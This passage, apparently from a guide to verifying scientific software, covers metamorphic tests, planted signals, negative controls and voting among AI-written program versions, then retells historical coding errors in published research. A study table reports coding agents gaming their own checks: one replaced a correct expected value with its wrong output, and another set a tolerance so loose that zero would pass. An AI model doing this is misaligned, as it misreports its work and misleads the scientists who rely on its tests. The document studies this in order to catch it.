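- Adding an arrow with a weight of zero must change nothing.

In tests on random networks and real ones from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, GNLab satisfied nine relations but violated the one about zero-weight arrows every time.

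The cause was the formula that converts an arrow's weight w into K, the level at which the regulating gene has half its full effect:

K = 2,000 − 1,950 × |w|

A stronger arrow gives a lower K, as it should. But at a weight of zero, K is 2,000, when it would have to be infinite for the regulating gene to have no effect. With GNLab's default settings, a gene that nothing regulates settles at a level of 1,000, so a zero-weight arrow from such a gene would change its target's production rate by 1/(1 + 2⁴), or about 6%.

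The code computed this formula exactly as the developer had specified, so a test based on the specification would probably have passed. The relation exposed the fault because it was based on knowledge of gene networks. Metamorphic relations can therefore test a program's method as well as its algorithm.

The other program, SeqMap, finds where short reads fit a genome, allowing a set number of mismatches. It is easy to check that a reported position fits, but hard to check that SeqMap found every one. Chen and colleagues wrote nine relations for it. For example, if a read fits nowhere and someone adds its sequence to the end of the genome, the read must fit there. If a read fits with two mismatches allowed, it must also fit with three. SeqMap violated none of the relations in five sets of random tests.

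Chen and colleagues then made 45 small random changes to the two programs' code to measure what the relations could detect. Only 12 of the changes affected the functions under test, nine in GNLab and three in SeqMap, and all 12 altered programs violated at least one relation.

The three SeqMap results are good evidence, since the original program had passed every test. The GNLab results are less clear, because the original program also violated the zero-weight relation that all nine altered versions violated. But at least five of the nine also violated a relation that the original had satisfied. The four relations about adding or removing genes detected none of the planted faults, so a long list of relations isn't necessarily a strong test.

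The method has since found problems in more widely used software. *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* reports violations in the aligners BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2, though the clear faults among them were minor. In *Metamorphic Testing in Bioinformatics Software*, Stacy and Hauzel found inconsistencies that the developers' standard tests had missed in MetaCompass, which assembles genomes from mixed samples of microbes.

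#### When a violation is not a bug

Sometimes a program violates a relation because the relation is wrong. For example, many pipelines deliberately remove duplicate reads, because copying DNA in the laboratory can create them. Given a doubled file, such a pipeline would ignore the second copy and fail the test, even though it is working as intended.

When a species is added, a correct program for inferring evolutionary trees may rearrange the others, because the new species brings new evidence about how they are related. The relation Chen and colleagues suggest for such programs, that adding a species shouldn't change how the others are arranged, is therefore doubtful.

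In simulations, a test can fail for still more reasons that don't involve a bug. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) points out that the relation may not hold under the chosen boundary conditions, the altered input may be physically impossible, or the tolerance may be too tight. A scientist should rule these out before changing the code. Otherwise, an agent might rewrite a correct program to satisfy a false rule.

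LLMs can save time by suggesting relations. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) cites a study of nine software systems in which ChatGPT proposed useful new relations, but the experts who reviewed them concluded that humans still needed to check them.

#### AI-written models and simulations

In some fields, mathematics guarantees the relations. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) applies this to programs that LLMs write to find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Doubling every cost must double the minimum cost, and adding a constraint can never reduce it. A program that violates either rule is wrong. But these tests can miss errors. If an LLM leaves out a constraint on the number of drivers, and the cheapest schedule needs few drivers anyway, the output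 will be the same with or without the constraint.

Simulations of heat, fluids or structures can be tested in a similar way. They divide space into a grid, and a finer grid should bring the result closer to a fixed value at a predictable rate. For many common methods, halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. If three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, give 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01, the changes are 0.12 and 0.03, so the second is a quarter of the first, as expected. Changes of 0.12 and 0.10 would suggest a bug or a grid that is still too coarse. But a program that accurately solves the wrong equation will pass, because its results also converge at the expected rate.

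*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes a system that automates this test. It also checks whether the problem has a single, stable solution and puts a limit on the size of the error. None of these checks requires knowing the right answer. Across 134 test cases in 12 scientific fields, the system reduced the rate of silent errors from 42% to 1.5%, or two cases. Judging its practical value also requires knowing the share of correct simulations it accepts, because a system that rejected everything would have no silent errors.

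### Planted signals

The halved counts and the reversed directions pass the obvious metamorphic tests, but adding a known signal to the data catches both errors. For the read counter, the scientist adds 100 reads that lie inside gene A. The count for gene A must rise by 100, but a program that halves every count will raise it by only 50.

To test a comparison of two groups, a scientist could take 20 untreated samples and split them at random into two groups of ten. Any differences between the groups should be due to chance. The scientist then picks 200 genes and halves their activity in the first group, making them twice as active in the second.

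The best way to do this is to keep or delete each read from those genes at random, with equal probability. Doubling the counts in the second group is simpler but makes the noise unrealistic. A count of about 100 typically varies by about 10 from counting noise alone. Doubling it gives a count of about 200 that varies by about 20, while a real count of 200 varies by only about 14.

Suppose the program then reports 176 genes, of which 160 are among the 200 planted ones. It has found 80% of the planted differences, and 9% of the genes it reports are false positives, which is consistent with a false discovery rate of 10%. If it reports the planted increases as decreases, it has swapped the baseline and comparison groups.

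A planted signal tests only the steps after the point where it is added. Altering the count table doesn't test the aligner, so a scientist who wants to test the whole pipeline has to add or remove reads in the FASTQ files. The result also depends on the signal. A program that finds 80% of twofold changes in very active genes may find far fewer in weakly active ones, and it may miss an effect that appears in only half of the treated samples. It helps to plant signals of several sizes, including the size of the effect the scientist hopes to find.

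### Negative controls

A negative control is an input with no real effect to find. The usual way to make one is to shuffle the group labels, which breaks any link between the labels and the measurements. The p-values should then be roughly uniform, as in the earlier example, where about 1,000 of 20,000 genes fell below 0.05 by chance.

Suppose a program accidentally loads every sample twice. It then treats the copies as additional data, so its test statistics are too large by a factor of about √2. In a large study, after shuffling, around 17% of genes would have p-values below 0.05, or about 3,300 genes instead of 1,000. In the real analysis, the extra low p-values would look like the result of an unusually successful experiment.

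The scientist should look at the average over many shuffles, because genes often rise and fall together and a correct program can report far more or far fewer than 1,000 genes in a single run. Small studies allow only a few different shuffles. In the airway-cell experiment, each of the four cell lines has one treated and one untreated sample, so shuffling within the lines gives 16 arrangements. Eight of these are the other eight with the two groups swapped, and one of the remaining eight is the real experiment, which leaves seven controls. These controls are imperfect because a mixed group still contains the drug's effects, which add to the variation and make some p-values too high.

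When a study measures many cells from each person, the scientist has to keep each person's cells together when shuffling the labels. Cells from one person resemble each other, so a program that treats 1,000 cells from each of six people as 6,000 independent samples will report too many differences. Shuffling the labels of individual cells hides this mistake because it spreads each person's cells over both groups.

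Shuffling can't reveal a batch effect that coincides with the treatment, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the batches. To detect such an effect, the scientist could compare untreated samples from different batches. The *ReCount* comparison of two studies of the same people was in effect such a control.

Negative controls and planted signals need to be used together. A program that finds nothing in any dataset will pass every negative control, and a program that reports every gene will find all the planted ones.

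### Comparing independent programs

None of these tests requires a second program, but some errors are consistent enough to pass all of them. If the aligner, the counter and the statistics each have a small bias, every relation may hold approximately while the final numbers are wrong. Comparing the results with those of programs that other people wrote can reveal such errors.

#### Nine seismic packages

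In 1994, Hatton and Roberts published the best-known comparison in science. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) gives a later account. Oil companies find places to drill by sending sound waves into the ground and processing the echoes. Competing companies had written their own software for this in secret. Hatton and Roberts gave nine of these packages the same data. Fourteen of the processing steps used published algorithms, and a 46-page document fixed every setting.

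The packages agreed to within 0.001% after reading the data from tape, but they differed by around 8% by the fourth checkpoint and around 100% by the end. Agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one, while geologists relied on two or three for some of their conclusions. Hatton estimates that the differences could put a $20 million well in the wrong place. According to the 1994 paper's abstract, reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

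Differences between computers can't explain most of this, because in an earlier test, a single package run on several machines gave results that agreed to four figures. Some packages also made clear errors, shifting the data by one or two time steps, which is the typical result of counting from one instead of zero. Hatton and Roberts reported several discrepancies to the developers. Each time, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy.

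Comparing the packages after every step made this possible, because the final outputs alone would have shown only that nine reputable packages disagreed. Looking for one bad package would also have been a mistake, because different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps. A scientist with two RNA pipelines should similarly compare the count tables before the gene lists.

#### Twenty-seven versions of one program

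Agreement between programs is good evidence that they are correct only if they rarely make the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers relied on this assumption when they built safety systems that took a majority vote among several versions of a program.

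Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the program with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested 28th version.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

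The students had made the same mistakes. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student had covered only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all affected versions from both universities. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working conditions wouldn't help much.

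#### What shared errors do to a majority vote

Suppose three programs are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and their errors are independent. At least two of them are wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The majority is therefore wrong on at most 0.73% of inputs. The actual rate may be lower, because two wrong programs won't always give the same wrong answer.

Now suppose that all three programs make the same error on 3% of inputs, and that each also makes independent errors on another 2%. Each program is as accurate as before, but the majority is wrong on between 3% and 3.1% of inputs, so voting removes less than half of the errors.

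### Asking several AI models

Writing a second and third version of a scientific program used to cost too much for most laboratories. An agent can now write them in minutes, so the value of comparing versions depends mainly on how often AI models make the same mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently.

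Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through the points has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them. Using different programming languages often didn't prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

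Ron and colleagues call their results strong evidence for combining several versions of a program. Across every possible group of three programs, a majority vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But one very bad program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48, and without it the average for a single program falls to about 173. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. So voting was excellent at removing errors that only one program made, but it did almost nothing about the error that programs shared.

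Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same thing on a wider range of tasks. They had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. The remaining programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time. A vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%.

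With three versions, voting achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three came from the same model, it achieved only 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The programs also shared more failures on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a scientist would most want an independent check.

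These were mostly small or older models, and it isn't clear whether better ones will share fewer errors. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate models. That study used mainly multiple-choice questions, where many models can choose the same plausible wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

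A scientist who wants a second version should ask a different company's model rather than the same model again, or preferably use an established program by human experts if there is one. Requiring a different method may also help, since two programs that use different formulas are less likely to make the same mistake in the algebra. None of this helps if the instructions are wrong, because three models given the wrong definition of a treatment group will probably all use it.

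### When a model writes the code and its tests

Agents usually write tests for their own programs, and often report that they all pass. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured how reliably passing these tests indicates a correct program in finite element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates.

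The researchers first gave 15 models 17 tasks and had them write programs and tests separately, without running anything. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the correct program and rejected all the faulty ones the researchers had prepared for it. A model's score for writing programs was a poor guide to the quality of its tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest test success rate, at 82.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna came third in testing with 74.3%, although only 54.1% of its programs were correct.

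Six of the models then worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. In 249 cases, an agent submitted an incorrect program. Hamdi and colleagues had other LLMs look for weaknesses in the agents' own checks, and many cases had more than one weakness.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out important cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on distorted shapes |
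| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as symmetry, which a wrong program can also have |
| The program and the test shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property in the same way in both |
| The agent adapted the test to the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong result |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's final change produced negative values for a quantity that can't be negative |
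| The tests accepted almost anything | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna set such a wide tolerance that an answer of zero would pass |

These percentages are approximate because the three LLM judges agreed completely on only 104 of the cases, and a fourth model decided the rest. They also cover only failures. Agents that submitted correct programs may have used equally narrow tests and been lucky, so the table doesn't show how much each weakness raises the risk of an error.

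The second row shows the risk of relying too heavily on metamorphic relations, which check properties such as symmetry. A failed check can prove that a program is wrong, but an agent that treats passing as proof of correctness can submit faulty code.

#### Separating the programmer from the tester

Hamdi and colleagues also tried using one model to write the program and another to test it. The tester received the task description and could run the program, but couldn't see its source code or the programmer's reasoning. It wrote its own tests, kept them for every later version, and decided when the program was ready.

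In one task, the programmer's first version matched a known exact solution to within about 0.00000000001. The tester tried other shapes and loads and found failures. It then used a metamorphic relation: if every point on an object's boundary moves by the same amount, the points inside must move by that amount too. One interior point didn't, and the programmer traced the error to a wrong derivative in the code. The third version passed all 27 of the tester's tests and the researchers' own.

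When GPT-6 Astra wrote programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. It was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote programs alone in a single pass. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test either model as a single agent that could run and revise its own code, so some of the gain may have come from running the code rather than from having a separate tester. The tester also approved wrong programs in six of 85 attempts, and in ten of 85 when the models swapped roles, so a second model's approval doesn't prove that a program is correct. Separate testing is still worth its modest cost, about $66 for all 85 attempts.

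#### Breaking the program on purpose

Planting errors in a program also shows how good an agent's own tests are. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when the same agent writes the program, writes the tests and judges the results. If the tests still pass after someone swaps two samples or removes the correction for sequencing depth, they weren't checking those steps.

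An agent can make such changes quickly, but many random changes don't affect the output, so no test can detect them. In the GNLab and SeqMap study, 33 of the 45 changes didn't affect the functions under test. It is more efficient to plant the mistakes that would matter most in the analysis, such as a reversed baseline or an off-by-one position. The scientist should choose these mistakes, and write at least a few of the hand-worked examples, before looking at the agent's code. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when it chooses which mistakes to plant.

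## How coding errors have reached published results

Many results from programs with silent errors have passed peer review, and in one case such results helped decide which drugs cancer patients received. The best-known cases all predate AI-written code, with the most recent being a study from 2020, a year before HumanEval. But an agent could easily make the same mistakes, such as reversing a sign or failing to sort a list of files.

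The damage from a coding error depends largely on how far the error spreads. It can affect later steps of the same pipeline, other users of the same program, people who reuse the data, and papers that build on the conclusion.

### Errors that ran through one pipeline

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory published five papers with incorrect structures of two proteins, MsbA and EmrE, that carry substances across the membranes of bacteria.

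To find a protein's structure, crystallographers send X-rays through a crystal of it and measure the resulting pattern of spots. The spots come in pairs, and heavy atoms in the crystal make the two spots in a pair differ slightly in brightness. The sign of that difference distinguishes the structure from its mirror image.

*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) explains that a program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two values in each pair while converting the data to another format. The swap reversed the sign of the difference between the two values without changing its size, so the later programs produced a mirror image of the protein.

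The usual quality statistics looked normal because they depend on the size of the differences, not their sign. Jeffrey showed this by reversing the signs in good data from two other proteins and running standard software on the altered data. The statistics barely changed, and the maps were mirror images of the correct ones and just as clear.

A sharp map would still have revealed the error, because protein helices almost always twist to the right and the ones in the map would have twisted to the left. Jeffrey could see the direction of the twist at a resolution of 3.8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimeter), but it was very hard to see at 4.5, the resolution of the first MsbA study. Chang's group therefore fitted right-handed helices into a mirror-image map and connected some of them in the wrong order.

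The one warning sign was MsbA's high free R factor, which measures how badly a structure fits a part of the data that the researchers hold back. The group attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and replaced the single structure with 16 overlapping copies. This lowered the free R factor by 7 percentage points, but the gap between the fit to the held-back data and the fit to the rest grew from 7 to 11 points, which is a sign of overfitting. Like rounding adjusted counts to satisfy DESeq2, the change removed the warning without correcting the error.

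Comparing the structure with a known one wouldn't necessarily have revealed the error. Part of MsbA resembles a protein whose structure was already known. For MsbA from one of the bacteria, 195 atoms of the wrong structure matched that protein to within 1.3 ångströms on average, while 176 atoms of the correct structure matched it to within 1.5. The wrong structure matched slightly better, perhaps because the group knew about the resemblance when building it.

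The five papers also seemed to support one another. Each had its own experimental data, but the conversion program reversed the signs every time, and the earlier structures influenced how the group interpreted the later maps. Running the program on high-resolution data from a protein of known structure could have exposed the mistake before the first paper.

Other laboratories exposed the error by studying EmrE and a relative of MsbA. Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew the papers published in *Science* in *Retraction* (2006). Corrected structures and the other retractions followed in 2007. In *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Gawrylewski reports that Chang had considered the software's output as trustworthy as a social security number. Higgins, another researcher in the field, told Gawrylewski that the structures had confused people for five years.

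#### From a spreadsheet to clinical trials

Researchers at Duke University published erroneous results and then used them to treat patients. In 2006, a team led by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins reported that gene activity in a tumor could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work against it. The team had compared laboratory-grown cancer cell lines that a drug killed easily with lines that resisted it, then trained a predictor on the genes whose activity differed.

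Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the predictors from the public data. In a 2009 paper, they described several simple errors. Some gene lists were off by one row, so they named the genes next to the ones the software had selected. For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed.

A shifted gene list mainly affects the biological explanation, since the predictor can still use the right measurements. Swapped labels can reverse the medical advice, so that the predictor recommends a drug to the patients it is least likely to help. Neither error looks odd in the output, because a shifted list still consists of real genes and a reversed predictor still divides patients into two groups.

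Duke had already begun three clinical trials that used the predictors to choose between drugs, and more than 100 patients enrolled. The university suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after an outside review, and stopped them permanently in 2010. The team began retracting its papers that year.

In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had falsified data, so carelessness doesn't explain the whole case. Some of the published gene lists also contained genes that Baggerly and Coombes couldn't get from the software. The case shows how long simple errors can last when outsiders can't rerun the analysis, but the clinical trial can't be attributed to a bug alone.

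### Errors in shared software

A bug in a program can damage the results of any laboratory that uses it, so a bug in a popular program can affect papers from many unrelated research groups.

#### Files in the wrong order

In 2014, Willoughby, Jansma and Hoye published a protocol for identifying molecules, with Python scripts. A chemist measures a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which gives a number called a chemical shift for each atom. The chemist then calculates the shifts for several candidate structures and looks for the best match.

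Most molecules bend into several shapes, called conformers, and spend more time in those with lower energy. The calculated shift is therefore a weighted average, where the weight of conformer i is

w_i = e^(−G_i/RT) / Σ e^(−G_j/RT)

Here G is the conformer's free energy, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The energies and shifts are in separate sets of files. The script paired them by list position, which works only if both lists are in the same order.

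In a made-up example, a molecule has two conformers. One of its carbon atoms has a shift of 70 parts per million (ppm) in the first conformer and 74 ppm in the second, which has an energy 1 kilocalorie per mole higher. At room temperature, the conformers' weights are about 0.84 and 0.16, so the average shift is 70.6 ppm. If the script pairs each energy with the other conformer's shift, the average becomes 73.4 ppm. The weights still add up to 1, and 73.4 ppm is an ordinary value for a carbon atom.

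Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* reports that the script listed the files with a Python module called glob, which returns them in an order that depends on the operating system. Willoughby said the scripts had worked properly when they were new because the operating system sorted the files. Chemistry World reports that they gave the right shifts on Windows 10 and slightly wrong ones on Linux.

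Rerunning the script on the same computer would repeat the error. The error came to light in 2019, when Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi, tried to verify shifts that a colleague's group had calculated for compounds from cyanobacteria. The results didn't match, and Luo's supervisor, Rui Sun, traced the difference to file sorting, according to VICE's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*. Shuffling the files, a simple metamorphic test, would have revealed the error on any computer.

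In this case the error was less than 1 ppm, but it could be much larger for molecules whose conformers have very different shifts. Bhandari Neupane and colleagues, the Hawaiʻi team, published a corrected script in 2019. They pointed out that papers rarely name the operating system used, so readers can't tell which results to doubt. The original developers added a correction to their protocol in 2020. By then, more than 150 papers had cited the protocol.

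#### Genes that became dates

Microsoft Excel converts some gene names to dates, so SEPT2 becomes "2-Sep" and MARCH1 becomes "1-Mar". It can also turn a laboratory identifier such as 2310009E13 into the number 2.31 × 10¹³. Opening a text file in Excel with the default settings is enough to cause these errors, even if nobody has written faulty code.

A date in a list of genes is obviously wrong, but it is easy to miss in a file that may contain thousands of rows. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, found 23,861 converted names in 987 files, or about 24 per file. Excel stores dates as a count of days from the start of 1900, so reformatting the column as numbers turns 2 September 2016 into 42615, which is harder to recognize as a converted name. A program that later matches this table to another by gene name will find no match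 for that row.

Researchers warned in 2004 that Excel can convert gene names into dates or numbers. Ziemann and colleagues later wrote a program to search for this error in Excel files attached to papers published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015, and checked its findings by hand. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had converted names. In the journal that published the 2004 warning, the rate was 13.8%.

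Their paper received a lot of attention, but this had no visible effect on how often the errors occurred. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the search on open-access genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and found converted names in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9%. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33% throughout. The overall rate is higher than in the first search, but this doesn't show that the problem got worse, because the second search covered more journals and also recognized the five-digit numbers.

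The committee that names human genes eventually changed the names, so SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 is MARCHF1. This protects new human data, but when Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded the gene names of many other species into Excel, 1,544 still became dates. A Finnish version of Excel can apparently also read TAMM41 as January 1941, because *tammikuu* is Finnish for January.

Switching spreadsheet programs isn't a reliable solution either. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged while LibreOffice converted them. Five years later, Abeysooriya and colleagues found the reverse. They recommend analyzing the data with scripts and sharing it as plain text.

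#### A bug and a bad assumption in brain imaging

News reports in 2016 greatly exaggerated how many brain-imaging studies a software bug had put in doubt. They gave the number as 40,000 and treated two separate problems as one.

A functional MRI scan divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes. Researchers often look for clusters of neighboring cubes whose activity exceeds a threshold, then calculate whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce. The result depends on how similar the random noise is in nearby cubes.

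Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested the three most popular fMRI software packages on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They divided the people into groups at random, so the packages should have found a difference in only 5% of the comparisons. With some settings, the packages found one in up to 70%.

Most of this excess came from the packages' assumption that the similarity between cubes falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly at long distances, so large clusters arise by chance more often than this assumption implies. The software calculated its formulas as intended, so the fault was in the statistical method. The problem was worst when researchers used a lenient first cut-off, such as p = 0.01.

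The bug affected only AFNI, one of the three packages. For about 15 years, one of AFNI's programs had in effect searched too small an image, and so had underestimated how large a cluster could arise by chance. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in 2015, before the paper appeared, but the fix didn't correct the faulty assumption. They later argued that the bug's effect had been greatly overstated, since AFNI's false-positive rates weren't much worse than those of the other packages.

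The 40,000 figure came from the paper itself and was roughly the size of the whole functional MRI literature. The journal later removed the figure in a correction. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the more vulnerable kind of analysis, with a first cut-off of p = 0.01. Even these aren't all wrong, because a strong effect would remain significant after a stricter test.

### Errors in reused data

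Faulty data can spread an error to people who never run the faulty program. The clearest example is *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020), which searched sequencing data from 18,116 samples, covering 33 types of cancer, for traces of bacteria and viruses. It reported that most major types had their own microbial signature and that its models could tell cancers apart with very high accuracy. This suggested that a blood test for microbes might detect cancer.

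*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed the data and found two serious errors. The first was in the reference database. Some genomes listed as bacterial contained stretches of human DNA, so a program that compared reads with the database counted human reads as bacterial. Almost all the reads from a tumor sample are human, so missing even a small fraction of them when filtering out human DNA matters. If a sample had 500 million human reads and the filter missed 0.1% of them, 500,000 would remain that could be mistaken for microbial reads.

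The second error came from a later step that adjusted the counts for differences between laboratories and added a signal that wasn't in the original data. Suppose no sample contains any reads from a certain virus. A faulty adjustment might change the zeros to 1.3 in adrenal tumors and 1.1 in all the others. A model could then identify every adrenal tumor from this artificial difference.

High accuracy made the results convincing. The usual practice of testing a model on samples it hasn't seen offered no protection, because the adjustment had already marked those samples too. The easiest warning to notice was in the biology. The New York Times (2023) reported that one of the viruses associated with adrenal tumors was previously known only from shrimp in the Gulf of Mexico, and that bacteria known to grow on seaweed appeared to favor bladder cancer.

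Steven Salzberg, one of the study's critics, said his group had spotted the problems "almost right away" after downloading the data, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Most of the reported bacteria were absent, or hundreds of times rarer than the study had found. The authors retracted the study in June 2024. By then, other researchers had cited it more than 600 times, and several companies were trying to develop blood tests based on the idea, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

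Gihawi and colleagues counted more than a dozen later studies that had used the same data. Repeating the statistics in one of those studies wouldn't reveal the error, because it was already in the downloaded table, and someone would have to go back to the original reads to find it.

At least one team has since reanalyzed its data. After the study that supplied their starting data was retracted, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin ran an updated pipeline and couldn't reproduce their results. In *Retraction Note*, they withdrew their 2022 paper, which used tumor microbes to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. A journal has also attached a warning, *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024), to a paper on adrenal tumors while its authors reanalyze their data.

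Rob Knight, who led the original study, agreed that the retraction was warranted but maintained that the main conclusions were true. The study no longer provides evidence for a cancer microbiome, but its conclusions may still prove partly right, since errors in an analysis don't show that its conclusions are false. Salzberg told MDedge that the reanalysis can't prove there is no cancer microbiome.

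### How many later papers are wrong

Errors spread furthest through citation, but a paper can cite a faulty result without depending on it. In *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, Fu and Schneider estimated in 2020 that over 800,000 articles cite a retracted paper. That is about equal to the 23,000 known retractions multiplied by 35, the average number of citations for a retracted biomedical paper. This figure counts an article twice if the article cites two retracted papers, and it includes articles that criticize the retracted work or mention it only as background.

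The number of users or citations therefore says little by itself. Consider a hypothetical tool with a bug:

- 1,000 papers used the tool.
- The bug affects only certain inputs, which 10% of the papers had. That leaves 100 papers with some wrong numbers.
- In 20% of those, the wrong numbers change a conclusion. That leaves 20 papers.

A headline about 1,000 papers in doubt would overstate the damage fiftyfold, but the 20 papers with wrong conclusions are hard to find. If each paper recorded its inputs, someone could pick out the 100 and recheck only those. Otherwise, all 1,000 need checking. If each of the 20 has 35 citations, and 5% of the citing papers depend on its wrong conclusion, another 35 papers are affected, more than the original 20.

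The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With 30% and 50% instead of 10% and 20%, the tool would have produced 150 wrong conclusions.

#### Checking the chemistry papers

Fu and Schneider tried to replace such guesses with evidence for the NMR scripts. They took ten papers that the Hawaiʻi team had named as affected and checked whether each paper's main finding relied on the faulty script. Six of the main findings did not. Of those six papers, three cited the protocol to support a standard way of fitting a line to the calculated shifts, two used only an earlier step, and one mentioned the protocol as background.

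The other four had used the protocol to calculate shifts that supported their main findings. Even these could be correct, because the error appeared only if the chemists had run the supplied script on an affected operating system. So the error affected the main findings of at most four of the ten papers. The ten weren't a random sample, so this limit may not hold for all the papers that cited the protocol.

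Zheng, Fu and Schneider, in *How does a piece of unreliable code impact its citing publications?*, turned the method into two questions that a non-chemist can answer. The first is whether a citing paper's authors knew about the bug, for example because they cited the correction. The second is whether they used the protocol to support their main contribution. A paper is at risk only if its authors didn't know about the bug and used the protocol in this way. The second question can still flag sound papers because it doesn't cover which operating system the authors used.

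Experts can disagree about which papers were at risk. According to the *Dataset of 286 publications citing the 2014 Willoughby-Jansma-Hoye protocol*, one chemistry expert sorted 284 of the papers by whether they were at risk, and a second independently sorted 77 of them. After discussing their differences, they still disagreed about nine papers.

Each route of spread requires different information about the later paper.

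| How the error spreads | What someone needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Through a pipeline | Which later files the program made from the faulty one |
| Through shared software | Which version the authors ran, with what settings and on what system |
| Through reused data | Whether the authors started from the raw data or from the faulty table |
| Through citation | Whether the main conclusion would survive without the cited result |

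Papers usually answer the last question better than the others, because a reader can follow the argument in the text. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing unreliability propagation in scientific digital libraries*, give first priority in any automatic search to finding every paper that has inherited an error. This is sensible when people will review the results, since a false alarm takes an hour or so to read and a missed paper stays in use.

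#### Bugs that change nothing important

Many errors do not affect a paper's conclusions. Of the 987 files in which Ziemann and colleagues found converted gene names, 821 also contained other identifiers or genome positions that would let a reader recover the names. If the conversion happened only when the authors saved a final table for publication, they had already run their statistics on the correct names. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider these errors minor, but reply that they are a symptom of a wider problem with spreadsheets.

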